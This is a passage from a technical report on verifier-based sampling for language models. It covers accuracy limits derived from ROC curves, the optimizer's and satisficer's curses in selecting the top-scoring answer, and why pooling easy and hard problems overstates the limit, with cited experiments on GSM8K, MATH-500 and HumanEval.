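| 5 | 90 | 96% |

The ROC curve is infinitely steep at the origin, so it does not meet the smoothness condition of Dorner and colleagues. Iyengar's result for continuous scores still applies, because its limit is the value that precision approaches at the top of the score range. Accuracy approaches 100% slowly. With accept/reject selection, it is 77% with an average of 100 samples, 93% with 10,000, and 98% with a million.

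The result also depends on the shape of the distributions. If the scores of wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the likelihood ratio would peak at 2.2, near a score of 1.8, and then fall towards zero. Precision would peak at 36%, drop to 3% at a score of 5, and keep falling, so the limit would be zero. Distributions that look alike over most of their range can therefore have opposite limits. A judge that gives whole numbers from 0 to 10 has a highest possible score, so accuracy levels off below 100% if any wrong answers receive that score. Even when accuracy doesn't level off, the winner's score tends to overstate how good the answer is, which is a separate problem called the optimizer's curse.

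### Why accuracy can fall as n grows

Adding a sample to a pool changes the submission only if the new sample outscores the current best. The change helps on average if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be right, and hurts if they are less likely to be. Higher scores are always at least as reliable as lower ones when the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right.

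Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy never declines with more sampling if the curve is concave. For accept/reject selection, accuracy rises with the average number of samples wherever t(f) is greater than f times the slope at f. There, the accepted answers as a whole are more reliable than those at the threshold, so dropping the ones at the threshold raises accuracy. If the curve is concave, t(f) is never less than f times the slope at f, because the curve is at least that steep everywhere between the origin and f.

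For top-score selection with a concave curve made of straight segments, they rewrite accuracy as

1 − (1 − p) × Σ wᵢxᵢⁿ⁻¹

where the weights wᵢ are positive and sum to one, and every xᵢ is at most one. Raising such a number to a higher power cannot make it larger, so the sum never grows with n and accuracy never falls. A smooth concave curve behaves the same way, since straight segments can approximate it as closely as needed.

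Accuracy on a single problem can therefore fall with n only if the curve is not concave. Verifier B's curve is not concave, because its slope rises from 1 at the high level to 29 at the middle level, before falling to 0.1 at the low level. With this verifier, accuracy under top-score selection peaks at 69% with 12 samples and then declines. A non-concave curve does not guarantee a decline, however. If the average accuracy over many problems falls as n grows, at least one problem must have a non-concave curve.

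### The two rules on the same number of samples

The two rules share a limit but approach it at different speeds. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, accept/reject selection with a threshold that makes it draw n samples on average is at least as accurate as top-score selection. Their earlier abstract claimed this advantage without the concavity condition, although the theorem already required it. The August 2026 revision adds the condition to the abstract.

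The proof compares how strict the two rules are. Accept/reject selection uses a fixed threshold that a sample fails with probability 1 − 1/n. In top-score selection, a sample has to beat the best of the other n − 1, whose score varies from pool to pool. On average, a sample falls below that score with the same probability, 1 − 1/n. If the curve is concave, the variation adds more wrong answers in weak pools than it removes in strong pools, so it reduces accuracy.

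Accept/reject selection can be much more accurate than top-score selection. If it accepts only high scores from verifier A, it draws 21 samples on average and is right 83% of the time, while top-score selection with 21 samples is right 64% of the time. Verifier B shows why the theorem needs concavity. If accept/reject selection accepts only high scores from verifier B, it draws 50 samples on average and is right 20% of the time, compared with 45% for top-score selection.

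Top-score selection has practical advantages that this comparison leaves out. The user sets n directly, and the model can generate all n samples in parallel. With accept/reject selection, the threshold determines only the average number of samples, and a hard problem may take far more than expected.

### Results at small n cannot reveal the limit

With two samples, the gain from top-score selection over a single sample is p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1), so it depends on the area under the whole ROC curve. With a very large pool, accuracy depends on the curve's slope at the origin, which the area does not determine. In tests with up to ten samples, verifier B beats verifier A every time, by 17 percentage points at ten samples, so someone relying on those tests would choose B even though its limit is much lower.

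Accept/reject selection behaves similarly. Small budgets correspond to thresholds that accept almost everything, at the top-right corner of the curve. If the curve is flat there, the verifier can discard wrong answers without losing correct ones, and accuracy at first rises by p for each sample added to the average number drawn. If the slope there is 1, accuracy does not rise at first. Neither case determines the slope at the other end of the curve.

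Dorner and colleagues use this to prove an impossibility result. For any verifier whose limit under top-score selection is below 100%, and any number of samples n, they construct two other verifiers with limits of 0% and 100%. Both have accuracies as close as desired to the original's at every pool size up to n. They differ from the original only at the far left of the ROC curve, where f is below some small value δ. The verifier with the 0% limit ranks the top fraction δ of wrong answers above every correct answer, and the one with the 100% limit ranks some correct answers above every wrong one. Either change alters accuracy by at most n(1 − p)δ. For p = 20% and n = 100, a δ of 1 in 8,000 changes accuracy by at most one percentage point at any pool size up to 100.

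If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall as the budget grows, so the limit is at least as high as the accuracy already observed. The limit could still be 100%, and for accept/reject selection it could also be no higher than the current accuracy, even if accuracy has been rising up to the largest budget tested.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a fitted curve can predict well over a short range. Iyengar used two to six patches per issue on SWE-bench Verified to predict success with up to 16. For top-score selection, a fitted power law was off by 1.6 percentage points on average, while predictions from estimated score distributions and the binned formula were off by 3.3. For accept/reject selection at fixed thresholds, the formula was off by 2.7 points and the power law by 6.7. None of these forecasts extends to hundreds of samples. Estimating the limit requires labelled answers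 with the highest scores, which are scarce. In 1,000 samples, verifier A would give its high score to about 40 correct answers and only 8 wrong ones.

### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas using models from the Qwen3 and Llama families to generate and verify answers. They gave the generating model five worked examples and sampled its answers at temperature 1. The verifier reasoned through each answer and scored it from 0 to 10. In some experiments, they repeated the scoring five times and averaged the results, which produced more distinct scores and fewer ties.

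They sampled and scored 1,000 responses to each of a small number of GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered incorrectly in an earlier run. They used these responses to estimate each verifier's ROC curve and predict the accuracy of both selection rules, then simulated the rules by drawing repeatedly from the same responses. The predictions closely matched the simulations, with errors below one percentage point in one example that used Llama-3.2-3B as the generator. Because the curves and the simulations came from the same responses, this agreement confirms the formulas but does not test how well an estimated curve predicts accuracy on new samples.

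On one question, Qwen3-1.7B generated answers and larger Qwen3 models verified them. Top-score accuracy was almost the same for all the verifiers up to three samples and then diverged, as the theory allows. On another question, Llama-3.2-3B generated answers, and either the same model or a much larger Llama 4 model verified them. Accept/reject selection did better than top-score selection at the same average compute with both verifiers, even though the smaller verifier's ROC curve was not fully concave.

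They also ran both rules on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B as the verifier. Accept/reject selection stopped after at most 25 samples per question, and an empty submission counted as wrong. On both sets, accept/reject selection was more accurate than top-score selection at small average budgets, but top-score selection caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at small budgets but clearly differed at larger ones. The theorems apply to single problems, so these averages are separate evidence that the same patterns can appear across a whole benchmark.

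### Comparison with the optimal-transport analysis

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, also find a plateau, but they study a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Its t and f are fixed, so it occupies a single point on the ROC graph. They vary how far the system's answers may depart from those the model would normally give, and call this allowance "coverage", which is unrelated to pass@n. For each submitted answer, they divide the probability that the system submits it by the probability that the model generates it, and require the average of this ratio to be at most β. At β = 1, the system must behave exactly like the model.

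They then measure the gap between the system's accuracy and that of the best possible system under the same cap. The best possible accuracy is p + √(p(1 − p)(β − 1)), until it reaches 100% at β = 1/p. While the cap is tight, the gap widens as β increases, because an ideal selector benefits more from the extra freedom than a real one. In an intermediate range, it shrinks if the verifier accepts a smaller share of samples than the share that is correct, and otherwise continues to widen. Once β exceeds both 1/p and 1/s, the gap stays at

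(1 − p) × (1 − (p/s)(t − f))

Replacing s with tp + f(1 − p) simplifies this to f(1 − p)/s, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The plateau therefore equals the accuracy limit derived from Bayes' rule. For a verifier that gives scores, each threshold has its own plateau, and these plateaus approach the limit of Dorner and colleagues as the threshold rises.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the limit as depending on Youden's index, t − f, but it also depends on s. For example, a verifier with t = 81% and f = 1% has the same index as one with t = 90% and f = 10%, but at p = 20% the first has a limit of 95% and the second has a limit of 69%.

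They also conclude that rejection-sampling methods work better when the cap is tight and best-of-N methods work better when it is loose. Their best-of-N submits a random accepted answer from a batch, or any answer if the verifier accepts none. In this report's terms, that is accept/reject selection with a fallback, so their conclusion does not conflict with Dorner and colleagues' result, which is about top-score selection.

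## Correcting the winning answer's score for the optimizer's curse

A system that submits the highest-scoring of n answers may also decline to answer when that score is low, or show the score to the user as a measure of quality. The winning score is usually too high, even if the verifier's scores are right on average. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse, and Bayes' rule can correct it. The same bias appears when someone tries several verifiers or thresholds on a few problems and keeps the one that did best.

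### Why the highest estimate is too high

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it would average to the option's true value. The winning estimate is still too high on average, because an option is more likely to win when its value is overestimated.

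*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example in which three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning option is worth zero, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With two options the average is 0.56, and with ten it is 1.54.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof for options of any value, which compares the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, or it would not have won, and the winner's true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the winner's overestimate must average zero or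 more. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

The bias shrinks when the options differ a lot in value, since luck then seldom decides which one wins. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made the published figures too low. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives the right ones:

| Separation, Δ | Average overestimate, as first published | Average overestimate, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
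|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original figures appear to compare the winning estimate with the value of the best option instead of the value of the chosen one. At Δ = 1, the winning estimate averages 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's value. But another option is chosen 27% of the time, so the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average.

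Errors that all the options share do not contribute to the curse. If a judge scores every answer to a problem too high by the same amount, the winning score rises but the same answer wins. Another of Smith and Winkler's examples has two equally good options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated by a fixed amount. The winning estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time, with no bias on average, if the errors are always the same.

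### The winner's curse and the satisficer's curse

Papers on language models, such as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), often call this effect the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. In 1971, the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell hypothesized that when oil companies bid for a lease whose value nobody knows, the highest bidder "tends to be one who has overvalued the prize" (quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*). Thaler (1988) suggests demonstrating this by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

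In these auctions, many bidders estimate the value of one prize, which is worth about the same to all of them. In best-of-n selection, one system scores n answers, each with its own quality, so the optimizer's curse is the closer match. The auction would be a better comparison if several judges scored the same answer and the system kept the highest score.

A company should bid less to account for the winner's curse, or it will pay too much. Best-of-n selection involves no payment, though, and picking the highest-scoring answer may still be the best choice. Gelman's (2026) blog post *The optimizer's curse* argues that, for decisions in general, the curse makes the estimate over-optimistic without making the decision a bad one.

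Accept/reject selection has its own version of the optimizer's curse. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how people overvalue an option when they accept it because its estimate exceeds a threshold, even if there are no rival options. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a change with a true value of −1 and a normally distributed measurement error with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who accepts the change only if it measures above zero will accept it 16% of the time, and those measurements will be too high by 1.53 on average.

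Marks calls this the most general of the three curses. Top-score selection also fits the description, because an answer is selected only if its score exceeds a threshold, the highest of the other n − 1 scores.

### Shrinking the winning score

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers to a problem follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the verifier's score is that quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. Scores then have a variance of 2, so the winning score is, on average, √2 times as high as the largest of n standard normal draws.

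Quality and noise have the same distribution here, so if only their sum is known, there is no reason to expect one to be larger than the other. On average, each makes up half of the score. An answer that scores y therefore has an expected quality of y/2, which gives the following averages for the winning answer:

| Samples | Winning score | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
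| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Halving the winning score removes the bias at every n. For other variances, the correction follows from Bayes' rule. If quality has mean m and variance σ²_q, and the noise has variance σ²_e, then

expected quality = m + k(y − m), where k = σ²_q / (σ²_q + σ²_e)

When quality and noise are both normal, expected quality is a linear function of the score. Its slope, k, is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance equals the variance of quality, σ²_q, so k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in quality. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the mean. Smith and Winkler describe such Bayesian adjustments as "disciplined skepticism".

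The correction holds for the winner because it holds for an answer with any score. The other answers' scores are independent of a given answer's quality, so once that answer's own score is known, the fact that it won adds no information about its quality.

If m and k are the same for all the answers, shrinkage does not change their order, so the system submits the same answer. The order can change if the verifier checked some answers more thoroughly than others. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 on a single check with a noise variance of 1, while another averages 1.5 over four independent checks. Averaging cuts the second answer's noise variance to 0.25 and raises its k from 0.5 to 0.8. Its expected quality is then 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the first answer, so the system should submit the second answer.

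Ben-Haim raises the practical difficulty of obtaining the distributions. They have to come from labelled answers, and the variances have to describe differences between answers to the same problem. Landesberg (2026) shows how much this matters in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

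The judge's scores matched the reference scores mainly on which prompts had good responses overall, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to one prompt. Landesberg's figures imply a k of about 0.8 when all responses are pooled, but about 0.4 within a prompt. Someone who used the pooled value would keep about twice as much of the winner's lead as they should.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the corrected score is the precision at that score. In the earlier example, with p = 20% and a likelihood ratio of 20, the precision at verifier A's high scores was 83%. A score of 95% for such answers needs correcting, but a score of 83% does not, even if it is the highest of a hundred. On a harder problem with p = 5% and the same likelihood ratio, the corrected score is 51%. So probabilities that are correct on average over many problems can still be too high on the hard ones.

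### Why the curse does not imply an accuracy limit

The optimizer's curse is a bias in an estimate. The curse and an accuracy limit can each occur without the other. In the normal example, the error in the winning score grows from 1.09 with 10 samples to 1.77 with 100, even as the winner's true quality rises by the same amounts. That quality keeps rising without bound, though very slowly.

With the yes-or-no verifier at p = 20%, t = 90% and f = 10%, each accepted answer has a 69% chance of being right. If the system reports 69% as the winning answer's score, that score will be correct on average, so there is no optimizer's curse, but accuracy still cannot exceed 69%.

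Accuracy has a limit below 100% when wrong answers remain a share of even the highest-scoring answers, which depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its origin. A similar condition applies when quality varies continuously. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of true value and independent error, where only answers scoring above a threshold are accepted. As the threshold rises, the average true value of accepted answers grows without bound if true value has no upper bound and large errors become rare quickly enough, as they do in a normal distribution.

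Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. An extremely high score then almost always comes from one huge error, so as n grows, the winning answer's average true value eventually falls back to that of unselected answers. No fixed k can correct such scores, because the share of the score that reflects quality falls towards zero.

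Kwa and colleagues found that one reward model's scores for 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests that its errors are not heavy-tailed. However, they also think that the errors are probably not independent of true value in practice. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits how much the winning score can be inflated, but it does not guarantee that true quality rises.

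Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns in quality as n grows: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. They state a theorem that rules out more than one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. Suppose that the lowest 50% of scores belong to wrong answers, the next 49% to correct ones, the next 0.99% to wrong ones, and the top 0.01% to correct ones. Choosing the top-scoring answer is then right 49% of the time with one sample, 90% with ten, 10% with 1,000, and almost always with 100,000.

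### The curse in selection by judge models

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how much a judge overrates the answers it selects. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged them without seeing the unit tests that defined a correct program. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. When the judge chose from 16 programs, the gap was 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

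The first 20 points are ordinary bias, since the system had not yet selected anything. Selection added the other 39. Because the judge could only accept or reject, the error from selection is closer to the satisficer's curse than to the optimizer's curse. With 16 programs to choose from, the system nearly always finds one that the judge accepts, whether or not any of them is correct.

A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, had a gap of 38 points with 16 programs. When it had to commit to its own solution before judging, the gap disappeared with one program but was still 23 points with 16. Its approval rate was then right on average before selection but much too high afterwards, so checking a judge on randomly chosen answers is not enough to show that its verdict on a selected answer is reliable.

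*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents, which gather evidence to answer questions. The judges picked the verified answer less often when it was grouped with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it was paired with one. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the verified answer has to outscore every alternative, and a single inflated score is enough to beat it.

### Choosing settings on a small pilot

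The optimizer's curse also arises when someone chooses n, a threshold or a verifier by its results on a pilot, a small set of problems with known answers. Suppose ten verifiers would each give a true accuracy of 70%, and someone tests each on 100 problems. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, or about 7 points, so the winning verifier will appear to reach about 77%.

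Testing all the verifiers on the same problems gives their scores some errors in common, which reduces the bias. If their results had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would be 3.5 points. Choosing among neighbouring thresholds or values of n tends to cause less bias than choosing among unrelated verifiers, because neighbouring settings usually give very similar results.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions of its instructions and kept the best if it scored higher than the current version on a small test set. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a program that optimises prompts. On a task of classifying bank customers' questions, GEPA's score on 16 validation items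 rose by 18.8 points, while its accuracy on separate items rose by only 1.2.

The same problem affects anyone who uses a public leaderboard to choose a generator or a judge. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed 173 entries on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

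The simplest correction is to test the chosen setting again on fresh problems. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 test items, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain. It also cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain.

Shrinking each measured gain requires no new problems. It removed most of the average bias across 151 runs, but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. Hu and Tang attribute these to errors that all the candidates share, which cannot be detected by comparing the candidates with each other.

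Other methods make fuller use of the data. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a set of problems in two, use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and average the results. The average estimates the performance of the whole selection procedure, which may differ from that of the one setting a user finally adopts.

In their leaderboard study, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues instead draw many smaller random sets of tasks and rank the models again on each. They measure how far the winner's score on the smaller set exceeds its score on the full set, then scale the difference down to allow for the full set's larger size. In tests that used half the tasks to choose the winner and the other half to check its score, this correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

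In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the bias was largest when samples were small, measurements were noisy and the options were nearly equal in value, but some corrections made the estimate too low in those conditions. When one option was clearly better than the rest, the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate.

Correcting for the bias may not improve the choice. Hu and Tang tried a Bayesian rule that accepted a new instruction only if its estimated gain was positive after shrinkage, and another rule that chose a candidate on half of the test items and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 items, the two rules scored 2.1 and 1.6 points lower than keeping the highest scorer, though both differences could be due to chance.

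## Averaging the limit over easy and hard problems

The formula for the accuracy limit applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark contains many problems, some much harder for the model than others, and its accuracy limit is the average of their individual limits. Putting average values of p, t and f into the formula instead usually gives a number that is too high.

Suppose two problems have single-shot accuracies of 90% and 10%, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 25% of wrong ones. The limits are 97% and 31%, which average 64%. Applying the formula to the average single-shot accuracy of 50% gives 80% instead.

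### Why pooling overstates the limit

If t and f are the same on every problem, the limit depends only on p:

L(p) = tp / (f + (t − f)p)

Its slope is tf / (f + (t − f)p)², which is positive, and its second derivative is −2tf(t − f) / (f + (t − f)p)³, which is negative when t > f > 0. The curve is therefore concave in p, rising but getting flatter. Its slope falls from t/f at p = 0 to f/t at p = 1, or from 4 to 0.25 with the verifier above. If two problems start with the same p, raising p for one and lowering it for the other by the same amount leaves the average p unchanged but lowers the average limit.

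This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. The two are equal here only if p is the same on every problem.

Concavity also gives a lower bound. The curve starts at L(0) = 0 and ends at L(1) = 1, so it lies on or above the straight line between those points, and the limit on a problem is never below p. A benchmark's limit therefore lies between its average single-shot accuracy and the pooled figure. Its position between them depends on how much p varies, as these benchmarks show. All have an average p of 50%, with t = 100% and f = 25%:

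| Single-shot accuracy on each half of the problems | Pooled formula | True limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% and 30% | 80% | 77% |
| 90% and 10% | 80% | 64% |
| 100% and 0% | 80% | 50% |

In the last row, the verifier cannot help, because the model is either always right or always wrong.

The pooled formula also has a direct meaning. Suppose someone draws the same number of samples on every problem, puts all the answers together, and calculates t over all the correct ones and f over all the wrong ones. The formula then gives the precision of all the accepted answers in the pile. Easy problems supply more accepted answers than hard ones, so they count for more. A system that samples until the verifier accepts something submits one answer per problem, so every problem counts equally. The difference is exactly

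pooled figure − true limit = covariance of s and precision / average of s

where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample on a given problem. This holds even if t and f vary, so pooling overstates the limit whenever problems with more acceptances also tend to have higher precision.

Iyengar's results on MATH-500 suggest that the gap can be large in practice. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered each of the 500 problems 100 times and gave 11,015 wrong answers, which implies a single-shot accuracy of 78%. With the judges' pooled acceptance rates of 93.1% for correct answers and 50.7% for wrong ones, the formula gives a limit of 87%, but accept/reject selection with those judges reached about 81%.

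### A model with two kinds of problem

The easy and hard HumanEval+ tasks in the model by Stroebl and colleagues, with t = 100% and f = 25%, show how large the gap can be. They counted a task as easy if Llama 3.1 8B's single-shot accuracy on it was at least 50%:

| | Easy | Hard | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems | 58% | 42% | 100% |
| Single-shot accuracy, p | 87% | 13% | 55.9% |
| Probability of acceptance, s | 90.3% | 34.8% | 66.9% |
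| Limit from the formula | 96.4% | 37.4% | 83.5% |

The true limit is 0.58 × 96.4% + 0.42 × 37.4%, or 71.6%. Pooling overstates it by 12 percentage points.

Better tests would shrink this gap but not remove it. If f were 1% instead of 25%, the pooled formula would give 99.2% and the true limit would be 97.3%. The share of wrong answers would then be 2.7%, more than three times the 0.8% that the pooled formula predicts.

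The model is too simple to give Llama's actual limit. Each group still averages over problems of different difficulty, so dividing the problems more finely while keeping f fixed would lower the limit further. The tests also differ in quality. Stroebl and colleagues analysed 150 HumanEval+ tasks, and on 70 of them, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed the original tests were correct. They attribute most of the false positives to tasks with poor tests.

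Some problems have no measurable limit, because the verifier accepts none of the samples. Stroebl and colleagues calculated bounds by assuming that future accepted solutions to those problems would be either all correct or all wrong. For Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, the verifier accepted no solutions to a substantial fraction of the problems, even after 1,000 samples each.

### Why late acceptances are less trustworthy

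On any one problem, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. But across a benchmark, the problems that reach a tenth attempt are mostly hard ones, so answers accepted that late are less likely to be correct on average.

In the two-type model, the verifier rejects a sample 9.75% of the time on an easy problem and 65.25% of the time on a hard one. After one rejection, easy problems that are still unanswered make up 0.58 × 0.0975, or 5.7%, of the benchmark. Hard ones make up 0.42 × 0.6525, or 27.4%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unanswered problem is hard has risen from 42% to 83%. Each further rejection raises it again:

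| Attempt | Probability that the problem is hard, before this attempt | Precision of answers accepted at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 37% |

From the third attempt on, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Precision then settles at 37%, the limit for hard problems.

The same shift occurs when difficulty varies continuously. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget of attempts among many problems. With an error-free verifier, a problem with single-shot accuracy p remains unsolved after n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so they find the distribution of p among unsolved problems by multiplying the original distribution by that factor and rescaling. If p starts with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on 0 to 1 with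 parameters α and β, its average among the unsolved problems is α/(α + β + n). With α = β = 0.5, the average falls from 50% to 4.5% after ten failures. When the verifier makes errors, the factor becomes (1 − s)ⁿ. Rejections are then still evidence that a problem is harder if t and f are fixed and t is greater than f.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove that the wrong share is higher when the verifier first accepts an answer on a later attempt. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, that f is fixed, and that p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The probability that the first acceptance comes at attempt N is s(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹. Each extra attempt multiplies this by 1 − s, which is smaller for easier problems, so a later acceptance makes low values of p more likely, and precision is lower at those values. The argument works for any distribution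 in which p varies, including the two-type model.

How far precision eventually falls depends on the hardest problems. In the two-type model, the share of late acceptances that are wrong levels off at 63%. If p can be arbitrarily close to zero for some problems, as Rao and colleagues assume, that share approaches 100%.

### Solving more problems while precision falls

Two measures of performance can move in opposite directions as the number of attempts increases. One is the share of all problems that the system solves, counting an empty submission as a failure. The other is the precision of the answers it submits. In the two-type model, they change as follows:

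| Attempts allowed | Solved | Wrong answer submitted | No answer | Precision of submitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 79% |
| 4 | 69% | 24% | 8% | 74% |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 0.6% | 72% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% | 72% |

Under accept/reject selection with a fixed threshold, more attempts never reduce the share of problems solved, because they never reduce the chance of solving any given problem. Precision falls because the extra answers come increasingly from hard problems. Going from two attempts to ten solves another 7% of the problems but adds wrong answers on another 11%, which matters if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

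Both measures approach 71.6% as the number of attempts grows, precision from above and the other from below. With one attempt, precision is 83.5%, the same as the pooled figure, because each problem then contributes in proportion to its chance of acceptance. Someone who finds that 84% of the accepted answers in a single-attempt trial are correct would therefore overestimate how often a system that keeps sampling is right.

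The reward formula in the appendix to Stroebl and colleagues' paper gives late attempts too much weight. As printed, it calculates the chance of reaching an attempt from the updated probabilities that a problem is easy or hard, when it should use the original ones. With the paper's values, the chances of acceptance at the first three attempts add up to 107%. The table above uses the original probabilities.

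Their experiments show the same decline in precision. They drew 200 samples per task on HumanEval, and the share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for the language model, as in the two-type model. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

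### Human checks of accepted answers

Rao and colleagues also tested the prediction on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and an automatic verifier accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. In the two later groups, the verifier had rejected every earlier attempt. Three people with PhDs in mathematics then checked 100 randomly chosen accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models checked 1,000 from each group:

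| Attempts needed | Judged wrong by human experts | By DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | By Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors. The model judges found far fewer errors than the experts, but their figures rise in the same way.

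Most of the rejected solutions behind these percentages probably reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, because the verifier had already matched each final answer to a reference. The model judges were instructed to fail such solutions. The wrong share would be much lower for a system graded only on final answers.

The first group also leaves out problems on which the first two solutions both passed. These are probably the easiest problems, so including them would likely bring the share of wrong solutions among early acceptances below 28% and widen the gap with late acceptances.

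### When the verifier's rates vary too

The verifier's accuracy may also depend on a problem's difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) divided problems into four groups by difficulty and found that language-model verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers on harder problems. One cause was that a verifier often worked out its own answer first, got it wrong, and then rejected a correct answer that disagreed. This happened in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. The verifiers' ability to reject wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty.

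This pattern makes pooling more misleading. Suppose the verifier in the two-type model accepts only 60% of correct answers on hard problems. The limit on those problems falls from 37% to 26%, and the benchmark's limit falls from 72% to 67%. But the pooled true-positive rate is still 96%, because 90% of the correct answers come from easy problems, so the pooled formula gives 83%, almost the same as before.

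Variation in f can have the opposite effect. With p = 20%, t = 90% and f = 10% on every problem, the limit is 69%. If f is instead zero on half of the problems and 20% on the other half, the limits are 100% and 53%, which average 76%. Pooling the problems understates the average limit here, because the problems with more accepted answers have lower precision.

Late acceptances can then be more trustworthy than early ones. Suppose a verifier accepts all correct answers. On half of the problems, p and f are both 50%; on the other half, p is 5% and f is zero. Precision is 69% at the first attempt and 98% at the fifth, because the verifier makes no mistakes on most of the problems that remain by then. So the decline in the two-type model depends on how both the verifier's errors and the model's errors are distributed.

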